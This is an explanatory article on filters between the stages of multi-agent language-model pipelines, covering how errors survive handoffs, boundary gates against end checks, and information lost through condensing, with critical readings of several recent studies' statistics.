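# Filtering data between the stages of a multi-agent pipeline: effects on reliability and safety

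## What is a filter between agents, and what is it meant to do?

A multi-agent pipeline is a fixed sequence of AI agents, or of single calls to a language model, in which each stage works on what earlier stages produced. The point where one stage hands its output to the next is called a boundary, or handoff. A filter is anything at a boundary that rejects, condenses, corrects or flags the data before the next stage reads it. Engineers use filters to reduce mistakes in the final result (reliability) and to keep mistakes from causing harmful or forbidden actions (safety).

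Suppose a company runs its supplier contracts through four stages. The first turns a scanned contract into clean text, the second extracts the terms, the third writes a one-page summary for the purchasing department, and the fourth recommends whether to sign. One contract requires ninety days' notice, but the second stage records thirty. The summary then describes the contract as easy to leave, and the recommendation to sign is partly based on that. The later stages processed their input correctly. A few lines of code between the second and third stages, checking each extracted number against its source clause, would have stopped the error. The survival rate is a useful measure of such damage. It is the share of errors present at an early stage that remain in the final output. If the extraction stage makes ten mistakes in a week and four reach the recommendations, the survival rate is 40%.

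Researchers who study handoffs often cut the later stages off from the source on purpose. The chain in *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) has a Collector that writes a neutral report on a text, an Evaluator that reads only the report, and a Decider that reads only the Evaluator's assessment and assigns the final label. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) uses a chain of stages to handle customers' cases. The prompt for each middle stage specifies that it will receive the previous stage's summary "and nothing else", so the stage doesn't see the tool results or the conversation with the customer. The alternative is re-grounding, which means showing a later stage the original source or problem again, along with the previous stage's output. In the contract example, the fourth stage would get the contract as well as the summary.

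Sources define "agent" differently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, reserves the word for a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through its tools and observes the outcome. By that definition the contract pipeline might contain no agents, since each stage could be a single prompt. Papers on pipelines often use the word more loosely, so the Collector, Evaluator and Decider count as agents although each only turns one text into another. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes workflows, which run models and tools along code paths that a developer fixed in advance, from agents, which direct their own process. Under this distinction a pipeline is a workflow, although a stage inside it may well be an agent that searches, calls tools and decides for itself when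 to stop. *Agent Capsules* (2026) defines a pipeline as a directed graph of groups that run one after another, while the agents within a group may run side by side, so a pipeline doesn't have to be a straight line.

### What filters do to the data

Rejection is the simplest case. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a system that checks handoffs against a written contract. In one example, a pricing agent correctly calculates a 40% discount, but the filter rejects the handoff because the contract allows only 10%. A filter that can stop an item or halt the run is a gate. Some gates hold back an action rather than a piece of data. If the contract pipeline may not recommend signing until the legal department has approved the liability clause, the missing approval is a blocker, a condition that forbids an action until somebody resolves it.

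Other filters shorten the data. In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025), fixed code detects a sub-agent's final report and triggers a step that condenses the findings for the manager agent. The manager has less to read but loses whatever that step leaves out.

A filter can correct an item itself or send it back with a note on what is wrong. In *StateGate* (2026), when a checkpoint between stages finds something missing, the pipeline gives the preceding stage a list of the gaps and runs it again. If gaps remain after a set number of retries, the pipeline stops.

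Flagging lets the data through unchanged and records a warning. Maat has a flagging mode, and Elina recommends starting any new set of rules with flagging, so that the organisation can see what the filter would block before it blocks anything.

### Who or what does the filtering

A rule-based filter runs fixed code, such as a schema check, a numeric match or a limit, without calling a language model. It always gives the same result for the same input, and it enforces only the rules someone has written. Elina separates two questions that code can check: whether the data is well formed, as the 40% discount was, and whether the governing contract permits it. A false statement that breaks no written rule passes both checks.

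A model reviewer is a language model that judges another agent's output. It can check things that no schema covers, such as whether a summary is faithful to the contract clause it summarizes, but its verdict is also model output and may be wrong in the same way as the text under review. An executed test runs the output and checks the result, which works for code and database queries but not for a contract summary. A person can also read each item, but this is slow and the cost grows with every item.

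Working systems mix these. *TAG* (Melamed, Zukerman and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes detection rules for Microsoft Sentinel, a security monitoring product. Its first stage produces a database query, which must pass 12 to 14 fixed tests, including one that runs it on live data, before two or three model reviewers check it. The first failure ends the round, so a malformed query never reaches the reviewers. Beforehand, an expert labels a sample of outputs as valid or invalid, with reasons, and another model rewrites each reviewer's prompt to bring its verdicts closer to the expert's.

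### Names and origins

"Progressive filtration" is a descriptive phrase for a chain of such filters, with no established use in this literature. The nearest published wording is "progressive filtering", which Melamed and colleagues use for a pipeline that works as a quality funnel. Of 931 candidate ideas for detection rules, 331 passed every stage. Most papers use other names for the same thing. *Agent Capsules* has quality gates, *StateGate* has boundary checkpoints, Elina writes of handoff validation, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) examines commit-boundary checks, which run just before a workflow commits its result. "Guardrail" is broader than any of these terms because it also covers filters that aren't part of a chain. In Anthropic's example, one model instance screens users' queries while another answers them.

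The practice goes back at least to *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), which arranged agents as a small software company with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. To keep messages from changing a little at every retelling, as in the telephone game, each role had to hand over documents in a set format (requirements, file lists, interface definitions) instead of chatting, and every handover had to meet a standard. In the first versions, agents still overlooked errors when they reviewed the code without running it, which Hong and colleagues attribute to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. They then had the engineer agent write and run unit tests, with at most three retries, and report that this raised the score on MBPP, a benchmark of 427 Python tasks, by 5.4 percentage points.

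Anthropic's post, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, describes a filter in its simplest form. Prompt chaining splits a task into a series of model calls, each of which works on the previous call's output. The developer can add a programmatic check, which the post's diagram labels a "gate", after any call. In one example, a model writes an outline, and a check confirms that it meets certain criteria before a model writes the document. Schluntz and Zhang advise developers to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves the outcome, and this advice applies to gates too.

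### The failures that filters are up against

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a collection of individually safe agents may still be unsafe. They list cascading errors and the loss of information between agents among the main ways such systems fail.

The standard catalogue comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, sorts failures into 14 modes, and its current revision draws on 1,642 traces (records of complete runs) from seven software frameworks. The modes fall into three categories:

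| Category | Share of failures | Example of a mode |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent disobeys the task specification |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | An agent withholds information or ignores another's input |
| Task verification | 23.5% | A check is missing, incomplete or wrong |

These percentages are shares of the failures that the taxonomy found, not failure rates. They also changed between revisions, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% from an earlier one. The order of the categories is the same in both, but the decimals deserve little weight, especially since a language model labelled the full set of traces and the models that produced the traces are now old.

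*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) ties each category to a place for checks: the specification that each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the joint output. Filters between agents check the handoffs and can help with accepting the joint output, but they do much less to catch problems in the specifications. If whoever wrote the contract pipeline's instructions forgot about liability, a filter that works from the same instructions will pass a summary that leaves liability out.

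Later work reports similar verification failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequential pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the upstream evidence had any substance. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs of newer models and found that incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode. It appeared in 66% of failed and 14% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash, in 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of that gap probably follows from the label itself, since a run that ends in a wrong answer has usually accepted an error along the way. Incorrect verification also does not always make a run fail, since half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs had it.

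MAST fits some pipelines better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some failure modes, such as lost conversation history, do not arise when each agent holds its own context. A chain whose stages read only one another's summaries is in some respects closer to a system with separate contexts.

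### One filter in numbers

A filter can err by letting a faulty item through (a false accept) or by removing or blocking a sound one (a false reject). False rejects halted eight runs in Elina's tests, where the filter mistook legitimately empty answers, such as "no declared allergies", for missing ones. These terms are less ambiguous than "false positive", whose meaning varies between papers. Melamed and colleagues use it for a bad output that the reviewer approves, while Elina uses it for an alarm over correct output.

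Suppose a filter reads 1,000 claims from the contract extractor, 100 of them false. It removes 75% of the false claims and wrongly drops 5% of the true ones, so it passes 855 true claims and 25 false ones to the next stage. Precision, the share of kept claims that are true, rises from 90% to 97.2% (855 of 880). Recall, the share of true claims that the filter keeps, is 95% (855 of 900).

If the extractor improves until only 10 claims in 1,000 are false, the same filter removes about 50 true claims to catch seven or eight false ones.

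| | 100 of 1,000 claims false | 10 of 1,000 claims false |
|---|---|---|
| True claims kept | 855 | 940.5 |
| True claims dropped (false rejects) | 45 | 49.5 |
| False claims caught | 75 | 7.5 |
| False claims let through (false accepts) | 25 | 2.5 |
| Precision, before and after | 90.0%, 97.2% | 99.0%, 99.7% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| True claims lost per false claim caught | 0.6 | 6.6 |

Whether a filter is worth using therefore depends on how much of its input is false. Let *f* be the share of incoming claims that are false, *c* the share of false claims that the filter catches, *d* the share of true claims that it drops, and *k* the number of lost true claims that would do as much harm as one false claim getting through. Leaving aside the resources needed to run it, the filter does more good than harm when *k* × *c* × *f* is larger than *d* × (1 − *f*). With the rates above and *k* =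 1, more than 6.25% of the incoming claims must be false. With *k* = 10, the threshold falls to about 0.7%.

Much then depends on *k*, which varies by application. Melamed and colleagues deliberately set it high because a bad detection rule that passes review ships to every customer, whereas the pipeline can regenerate a good rule that was rejected. The contract pipeline is a harder case. If the true claim that the filter drops is the liability cap, the summary goes out without it, and the purchasing department has avoided a visible error but now has an omission that nobody is likely to notice.

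Input quality also varies widely between boundaries. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested a rule-based gate on lists of requirements that pass between agents. During development, the gate accepted all 12 reference lists and refused 14 of the 24 that models had extracted. The sample is small, and the count alone doesn't show how many refusals were right. In the Microsoft pipeline, the first stage discarded 52.5% of its candidates and the last only 3.8%. A filter late in a chain tends to receive data that earlier filters have already cleaned, so with the same 5% rate of false rejects, it rejects more good items for every error it catches. This is true even if successive filters don't share their mistakes.

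## Why check at every boundary and not only at the end?

Suppose a pipeline has five stages, and each does its part correctly 95% of the time. If the stages fail independently and any one mistake spoils the result, the whole run succeeds 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77%. If a check after every stage catches and repairs 75% of the new errors, each stage's error rate drops from 5% to 1.25%, and the run succeeds 0.9875⁵ of the time, or about 94%.

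A single check at the end does just as well, so that argument for boundary filters is weaker than it looks. Without any checks, 22.6% of runs fail. An end check that catches and repairs 75% of the failed runs raises the success rate to 94.3%, slightly above the 93.9% for boundary checks, because a run with two errors needs two catches along the way but only one at the end. With *n* stages, an error rate *e* per stage and a share *m* of errors that a check misses, checks after every stage give a success rate of (1 − *me*)ⁿ. The end check gives 1 − *m*(1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ), which is never lower.

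The comparison overstates the benefit of boundary filters, because one of the five checks above sits after the last stage and a five-stage pipeline has only four boundaries. With filters at only those four boundaries, the last stage's errors go unchecked and the success rate is 90%. An end check would then need to catch only 57% of failed runs to match that rate.

So the case for boundary filters must depend on something outside the arithmetic. Errors may become harder to detect as they pass through the pipeline, so a check at the end would catch a smaller share of them than an early one. In the contract pipeline, fixed code can compare "thirty days" with the source clause, but it can do little to check a summary that calls the contract easy to leave.

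Checking at every boundary may also reduce the computation needed for repairs. If a repair means rerunning the faulty stage, checks after every stage cause about 0.19 stage reruns per run of the example pipeline (5 × 5% × 75%). With a single end check that can't locate the source of the error, 17% of runs have to repeat all five stages, which averages 0.85 stage reruns per run. Checking at every boundary therefore saves 0.66 stage reruns but adds four checks. It reduces total computation only if a check takes less than about a sixth of the computation of a stage, which is easy to achieve with fixed code and hard with a model reviewer.

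### Following planted errors through four agents

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, is the most direct test of whether errors become harder to detect. Singh and Pawar built a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. The Researcher, the only agent that sees the companies' filings with the US securities regulator, extracts figures from them. An Analyst computes changes and ratios from the Researcher's output, a Writer turns these into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks the narrative for internal consistency.

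In one illustration, the pipeline receives a wrong figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, an error anyone could catch by looking up the number. The Analyst computes an 8.3% increase from it. The Writer explains the increase as the result of supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer, which has nothing to compare the analysis with, approves it as sound.

Singh and Pawar's experiment used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of expert-annotated questions about real filings. A script altered 346 numbers in the Researcher's output, two or three per question, before the Analyst read it. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Singh and Pawar then searched each agent's output for the altered numbers in two ways. GPT-4o read the text without any sources and flagged suspicious claims. A numeric matcher,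 which is fixed code, compared the figures with the benchmark's reference answers, its evidence passages and the Researcher's original text.

| Output of | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the numeric matcher | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection rates for both methods fell most at the first boundary, where the Analyst turns raw figures into calculations. They changed little at the last one because the Reviewer mostly edits. In the final reports, neither method found 82 of the 346 errors. If detection fell as steeply as GPT-4o's in the five-stage example above, an end check would catch 53% of failed runs instead of 75%, and the success rate would be 89% instead of 94%, which would give early checks a moderate advantage.

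The decline probably overstates how much harder the errors became to detect. The percentages at every stage are out of all 346 errors, including any that were no longer in the text and so couldn't be detected. In a later experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the same sequence of roles on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tracked how many altered numbers were still present. Without any check, the share fell from 96.8% in the Researcher's output to 92.2%, 65.9% and finally 60.7%, a steeper fall than in either detection rate. The two experiments used different models, so one can't simply divide one set of figures by the other, but much of the apparent loss of detectability may be due to the Writer leaving numbers out.

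Even a more capable model misses some errors. Singh and Pawar tested four more models, also without sources, on the Researcher's output, where errors should be easiest to spot. Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of the errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. Altered percentages were often implausible, and the four models found 71% to 98% of them. They found only 49% to 86% of altered dollar amounts, because a cost figure that is wrong by a fifth can still look normal for a large company.

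Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling. The reasoning is sound, because even a skilled reader can't spot a plausible wrong number without a way to look it up. The level of the ceiling is much less clear. The models range from 51% to 87%, and the claim that the best of them would fall to 60–65% by the last stage is an unmeasured projection from GPT-4o's decline.

### Gates at every boundary against a check at the end

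The experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the pipeline with no checks, with a numeric matcher after the Reviewer, and with the same matcher at all three boundaries. In the last version, the matcher marked each refuted figure and gave the next agent the value to use instead.

| | No check | End check | Gates at every boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered numbers that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
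| Altered numbers that ended up corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of altered numbers | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that when checks happen matters more than whether they happen. The gates clearly helped compared with no checks. Of the 346 errors, 163 survived only in the version without checks and nine survived only in the version with gates (the paper's appendix swaps these two labels). The evidence that gates work better than a check at the end is less clear.

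The end check could detect errors but couldn't correct them. A check that changes nothing can't lower the survival rate, so the 2.3-point difference between 60.7% and 58.4% must be ordinary variation between runs. Because the experiment compares gates that correct errors with an end check that doesn't, it can't separate the effect of placement from the effect of correction. A fair comparison would have used an end check that passed its findings to one more agent or put the right figures into the report itself.

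The gates also matched figures against reference values for questions that experts had already answered. A company running such a pipeline would have the filings but not these values, so its gate would first have to identify which line of which filing a given figure comes from. The tested errors were also large. The gates accepted deviations of up to 2%, and Singh and Pawar expect them to catch fewer errors below 5%, which they didn't test.

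The same caution applies to the quality scores. A model scored each report for internal consistency without seeing the correct figures, so a coherent report based on a false number could score higher than an accurate report with a gap. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate flagged an error, the wrong value disappeared but the next agents did not carry the right one forward, which left a gap.

Singh and Pawar report that the gates lowered the score by 0.51 points compared with the end-check version, which scored 4.44. The version with no check scored 4.16. It differs from the end-check version only by a check that doesn't change the text, so the 0.28-point difference between them must be noise. The gated version scored 0.23 points below the version with no check, a smaller difference than that noise.

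Early correction can also prevent errors derived from the altered number, which these figures don't measure. An error seems to count as surviving only if the altered number itself is still in the text, within a 2% tolerance. An end check that replaced $71.2 billion with $63.1 billion would therefore count as a complete success, even though the report would still contain the 8.3% increase and the supply chain explanation. A gate after the Researcher would let the Analyst compute the change from the right figure. This may be the best reason to check early, and an experiment could test it by scoring the derived claims too.

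### How much each gate caught

Singh and Pawar report that the three gates detected 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives what they call escape probabilities of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. They take the last figure to mean that nearly 90% of errors are unrecoverable once the Writer has worked them into a narrative, and they use it to explain why checks at the end fail.

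The 89.3% appears to include errors that were no longer there. All three gates together detected 76.9% of the errors, only 1.5 points more than the first gate alone, so most of what the second gate flagged must have been errors that the first had already flagged. The confidence intervals point the same way. The interval for the third gate runs from 7.5% to 13.9%, about as wide as a sample of 346 would produce. Only 24.6% of the altered numbers, or 85, were still in the Writer's output when the third gate read it, and a sample of 85 would give an interval twice as wide. (That this 24.6% equals the first gate's escape probability seems to be a coincidence.)

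Dividing each gate's detections by the errors still present gives a different picture:

| Gate after | Detected, share of all 346 | Still present in the text | Detected, share of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

The sum assumes that every detected error was still in the text. On that assumption, the second gate did almost as well as the first, and the third found more than four in ten of the errors that reached it. The third figure is based on only 85 errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 54%. The third gate also received errors that the earlier gates had missed or the agents had failed to remove, and these were probably harder than average. Detection does seem to get worse when figures become prose, but by much less than 89.3% suggests.

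This allows a rough estimate of what a fair end check might have achieved. In the version without checks, 60.7% of the altered numbers reached the final report. If an end check removed 43% of these, that share would fall to about 34%. If it removed 74%, the share would fall to 16%, the same as with three gates. Both estimates assume that every number the check flags is removed. Even at the lower removal rate, the gap between the end check and the gates would be 18 points rather than 42.

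Singh and Pawar also advise engineers to spend on the first gate before any other, and call it more valuable than the other two combined. It flagged 75.4% of the errors, nearly all that any gate found, but 70.2% of the errors were still in the Analyst's output, possibly because the Analyst quoted the refuted figure next to the corrected one. The larger fall, from 70.2% to 24.6%, came after the second gate. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, since the version without checks also lost many altered numbers at that point. Measuring the first gate's value by itself would require running the pipeline with only that gate.

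### Why the product formula misses

Singh and Pawar describe the journey of an error as a Markov process, a chain of states in which the next step depends only on the current one. An error is first a raw fact, then a derived figure, then part of a narrative and finally invisible. To reach the end it must escape every gate, so they multiply the escape probabilities:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

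The measured survival rate was 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference to formatting changes (such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B"), rounding and unit conversion, all of which can prevent a match.

Formatting is probably part of it, but the formula has a more basic problem. It should predict the share of errors that no gate detects. In the paper, the three gates together detected 76.9% of errors, so 23.1% escaped them all, more than twice the prediction. Fewer than 23.1% survived because some undetected numbers drop out of the text on their own, as about four in ten did in the version with no checks.

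Multiplying escape probabilities is valid only if each one refers to the errors that reach that gate. Using the corrected rates makes the prediction worse, however, because 22% × 26% × 57% is about 3%. The prediction is wrong because it assumes that a gate's chance of catching an error doesn't depend on whether earlier gates missed it. All three gates run the same code against the same references, so a figure that the first gate can't match will usually get past the others too. The other two gates caught five of the 85 errors that the first missed, although some of the 85 were presumably no longer in the text by then.

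For the same reason, the calculation at the start gives each new error only one chance of detection. Assuming that an error missed at one boundary has another 75% chance of being caught at the next would overstate how many errors are caught. A later gate adds much more if it works differently from the earlier ones. Singh and Pawar also left two alternatives to gates untested. One is re-grounding, which here would mean giving the Reviewer the filings. The other is a structured handoff, in which every figure travels in its own field with a citation, so that it stays as easy to check at the end as it was at the beginning.

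### Do errors grow if nobody checks?

In the data just described, the number of altered figures fell at every stage even without a check, rather than multiplying as the word "snowball" suggests. However, Singh and Pawar expect a longer unchecked pipeline to preserve more of them. The count can't show how many new false statements resulted from the altered figures.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) looked at whole responses instead of planted numbers. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, with no filter between the agents. Each agent saw the original prompt and everything earlier agents had written, whereas the agents in the financial pipeline saw only their predecessor's text. The researchers split every response into single claims and scored each claim using both reference facts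 and a model's judgement. The resulting hallucination score runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score (lower is better) fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. In chains of two, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims between consecutive agents and classed 54.6% of the transitions as corrections or weakenings of a hallucinated claim and 7.3% as amplifications. Another 15.2% were deletions or overcorrections, where an agent dropped a claim or spoiled a true one. These deletions and overcorrections help explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while the hallucination score improved. A single agent had a worse hallucination score, 0.418, but better factual accuracy, 0.792.

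The improvement may have little to do with the chain. The averages for each model match the averages for each position to six decimals. GPT-5.3's score of 0.417564 is the mean of the two first-position scores, and Llama 3 70B's score of 0.272413 is the third-position score. It looks as if GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third. If so, the results can't show whether the third agent's text was better because two others had prepared it or because Llama scores better on this measure. Running the models in a different order would settle this. The study doesn't support the idea that errors must grow, but it is only weak evidence that they shrink.

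*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger error growth. It compares single agents with several kinds of agent team on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. In the current version of the paper, teams whose agents work independently amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 relative to a single agent, while teams with a central coordinator that cross-checks their work amplify them by a factor of 4.4.

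The factor of seventeen is what Kim and colleagues call trace-level amplification, an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the records of each run. It does not mean that teams gave seventeen times as many wrong answers. The paper also defines a task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which lies between about 1.1 and 1.3. The average success rates in the paper are 46.6% for single agents, 37.0% for independent teams and 46.3% for centrally checked teams. Computed from these averages, the task-level factor is 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for checked ones. Central checking brought the teams' success rate roughly back to that of a single agent.

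Kim and colleagues found that trace-level amplification did not significantly predict performance once they controlled for other features of the teams (p = 0.658), although its interaction with the single agent's success rate did. They attribute the differences between the arrangements mainly to efficiency and overhead. Their regression couldn't separate these explanations well, because each arrangement has the same amplification value on every benchmark.

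The study also has little bearing on boundaries in a chain. Its independent agents work side by side, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them, so no agent receives another's mistake. The coordinator both divides the work and checks it, so the difference can't be attributed to the checks. On PlanCraft, a benchmark of Minecraft crafting tasks whose steps depend on one another, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time and centrally checked teams 28.2%, so the coordinator's review did not make up for splitting the tasks among agents.

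### Checking each stage against the retrieved evidence

*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) describes CHARM, a framework that comes closer to a realistic set of boundary filters. It is built for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The pipeline works in five stages: it formulates a query, retrieves documents, reasons about them, uses tools and writes the answer. Each stage passes its output on as context, and the documents from early in the run stay available.

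CHARM monitors the run with three components. A small language model tests whether each stage's output follows from the retrieved evidence, a second component measures how far the meaning drifts from stage to stage, and a third checks for confidence that rises without good reason. CHARM combines the three signals with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the total reaches 0.55, it halts the pipeline and starts a repair, for example by retrieving again or returning to the last clean stage. CHARM doesn't need an answer key, which makes it a better model for a working pipeline than the numeric gates in the financial experiment.

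Mishra tested CHARM with GPT-4o on 1,500 runs with planted errors, such as a false document in place of the best search result. CHARM detected 89.4% of the errors and reduced wrong final answers by 82.1%. On average, it detected errors at stage 2.1, and it raised false alarms on 5.3% of clean runs. SelfCheckGPT, a detector that checks only the final output, detected 24.3% of the errors and reduced wrong answers by 18.5%.

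These results don't isolate the effect of placement either, because SelfCheckGPT and CHARM differ in method and evidence as well as position. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers from the model and looks for disagreement between them, without consulting any documents, while CHARM compares each stage with the retrieved evidence. CHARM also has four ways of repairing an error, and Mishra lists no repair rate for SelfCheckGPT. The missing comparison is again an end check with the same tools, which here would apply CHARM's evidence test once to the final answer and could send the run back.

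The scoring rule is also a problem, because Mishra counts a detection only if CHARM flags the run no later than one stage after the planted error. A detector that runs after the last stage could hardly ever meet this condition for an early error, so its 24.3% presumably comes from a different count. Under a looser rule, which accepts any flag before the final output, CHARM detected every planted error, so the later checks caught everything the early ones had missed. If errors quickly became undetectable as they moved through the pipeline, at least a few would probably have got through. Late detection therefore seems quite possible, at least where the evidence stays available. The argument for early checks is then mostly about cost, since CHARM can stop a bad run before the later, more expensive stages.

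Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Mishra also ran a small pilot on 50 runs that had failed without planted errors, and CHARM flagged 38. In the other 12, the error arose only in the final stage, where the model writes the answer and CHARM no longer monitors it. Filters between stages can't catch such errors, so a pipeline that checks every handoff still needs a check on the final answer.

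## What is lost when each stage condenses what it passes on?

A handoff can leave out what the next stage needs even if every statement in it is true. Checking the handoff against the source can catch a wrong number but can miss an omission, because an omission doesn't contradict the source. A basic result of information theory limits what later stages can do about the missing information.

Suppose X is the original contract, Y is the message that one stage writes about it, and Z is whatever the next stage makes of that message. If the next stage sees only Y, then

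I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Here I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, which measures in bits how much someone learns about X from Y. The formula, called the data processing inequality, means that processing a message can't add information about its source. If a contract's notice period is equally likely to be 30, 60, 90 or 120 days, stating it takes two bits. A stage that reports only "short" (30 or 60) or "long" (90 or 120) passes on one bit. However long a later stage reasons about "short", it will name the right number of days only half the time.

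*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), by Tran and Kiela, uses this to argue for a single agent. An agent with the full context can do at least as well as a pipeline, because it could write the message that the pipeline would have written and answer from that message alone. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a theorem that, under a logarithmic score, the loss equals the information about the answer that the full input adds to the message. In the notice example, the loss is one bit.

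The guarantee applies to an ideal reader, who uses everything in the context. A language model may overlook a clause on page 40 of a contract but find it easily in a one-page extract, even though the extract holds less information. *PACE* (2026) states that the argument holds only if both designs get the same budget of reasoning tokens and the single agent doesn't reason worse as its context grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* notes that in Tran and Kiela's own tests, which damaged the contexts by masking and substituting parts of them, the single agent's advantage reversed when the damage was heavy.

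A single agent may not see its whole context either. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) traces evidence through an agent's harness, the software that runs the model and its tools. The harness may shorten a tool's result before the model reads it, stop a worker before it finishes, drop old turns of the conversation, or fail to pass a worker's finding to the component that writes the verdict. Whether a cut removes something important depends on both the cutting rule and the layout of the data. For example, a rule that keeps the first 2,000 characters usually keeps the main points of a report that opens with its conclusions, but it drops the error from the last line of a long log.

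### What the boundaries cost in accuracy

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured this loss directly. They ran fixed pipelines in which the first stage read a mathematics problem and each later stage read only the previous stage's output. They then repeated the runs with re-grounding, which let every stage also see the original problem. The model, stages, prompts and cap on output length stayed the same. They call the gain in accuracy from re-grounding the decomposition tax, because it shows how much accuracy had been lost at the boundaries between stages.

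The experiment covered 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) with 1 to 24 billion parameters. The problems came from two benchmarks, MATH-500 and GSM-Hard, with the same 200 problems in both versions of each comparison. The largest tax in the main set of tests appeared when gemma-3-12B ran a four-stage pipeline on MATH-500:

| gemma-3-12B on MATH-500 | Problems solved |
|---|---|
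| Pipeline, later stages without the problem | 15.0% |
| Pipeline, every stage with the problem | 55.5% |
| Single call with the whole problem | 79.5% |

This model lost 40.5 points of accuracy. It is an extreme case, but most of the others lost accuracy too. Of the 20 models that ran the same pipeline with the same output cap, 17 had a loss on MATH-500 whose 95% interval excluded zero, and 16 had such a loss on GSM-Hard.

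Re-grounding closed 63% of gemma-3-12B's gap to the single call, which is also the median across all comparisons with a gap of more than five points. Even with the problem shown at every stage, the four-stage pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons. There is no good reason to split these problems among four stages, so the experiment is useful as evidence about the boundaries between stages, not as a model of a sensible pipeline.

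Re-grounding also lengthens the prompt, which might help by itself. To test this, Bu and colleagues gave three models a placebo, a copy of the problem that kept the layout and at least 60% of the extra tokens but blanked out all but at most one word. Accuracy changed by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points, so the added length alone didn't improve it. But they ran the placebo only on GSM-Hard, and the headline result is from MATH-500. They also didn't test whether the pipeline without re-grounding would do as well if it could spend the extra tokens on more reasoning or a second attempt.

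Showing the stages half of the problem's words recovered almost none of the loss, and showing them three quarters recovered only 15% to 40%. Bu and colleagues had predicted that recovery would grow roughly in proportion to the share of words shown. A mathematics problem with missing words often cannot be solved, so a mechanical cut, such as keeping the first half of a message, is a poor way to save tokens on this kind of material.

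### Quantities without relationships

The size of the tax depends heavily on what the instruction tells a stage to keep. Some of the pipelines begin with a condensing stage, which has to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". Consider this problem:

*Mara is four times as old as Ben. In three years, their ages will add up to 46. How old is Ben?*

A stage that follows the instruction literally writes down 4, 3 years, 46, and "find Ben's age". Every item is correct, but the list also fits a problem in which Mara is four *years older* than Ben, rather than four times as old. Ben is 8 in the original problem and 18 in the other one. The next stage receives the same message in both cases, so any answer it gives must be wrong for at least one of them. A more capable model might guess that "four times" is likelier in a textbook, but it couldn't tell from the message which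 problem was the original.

A filter that checks for errors wouldn't help either. The numeric gates in the financial-report experiment, for example, would have passed this list because all three numbers match the source. The list has perfect precision but incomplete recall. To catch the omission, a filter has to check whether the message is sufficient to solve the problem, which requires the problem as well as the message.

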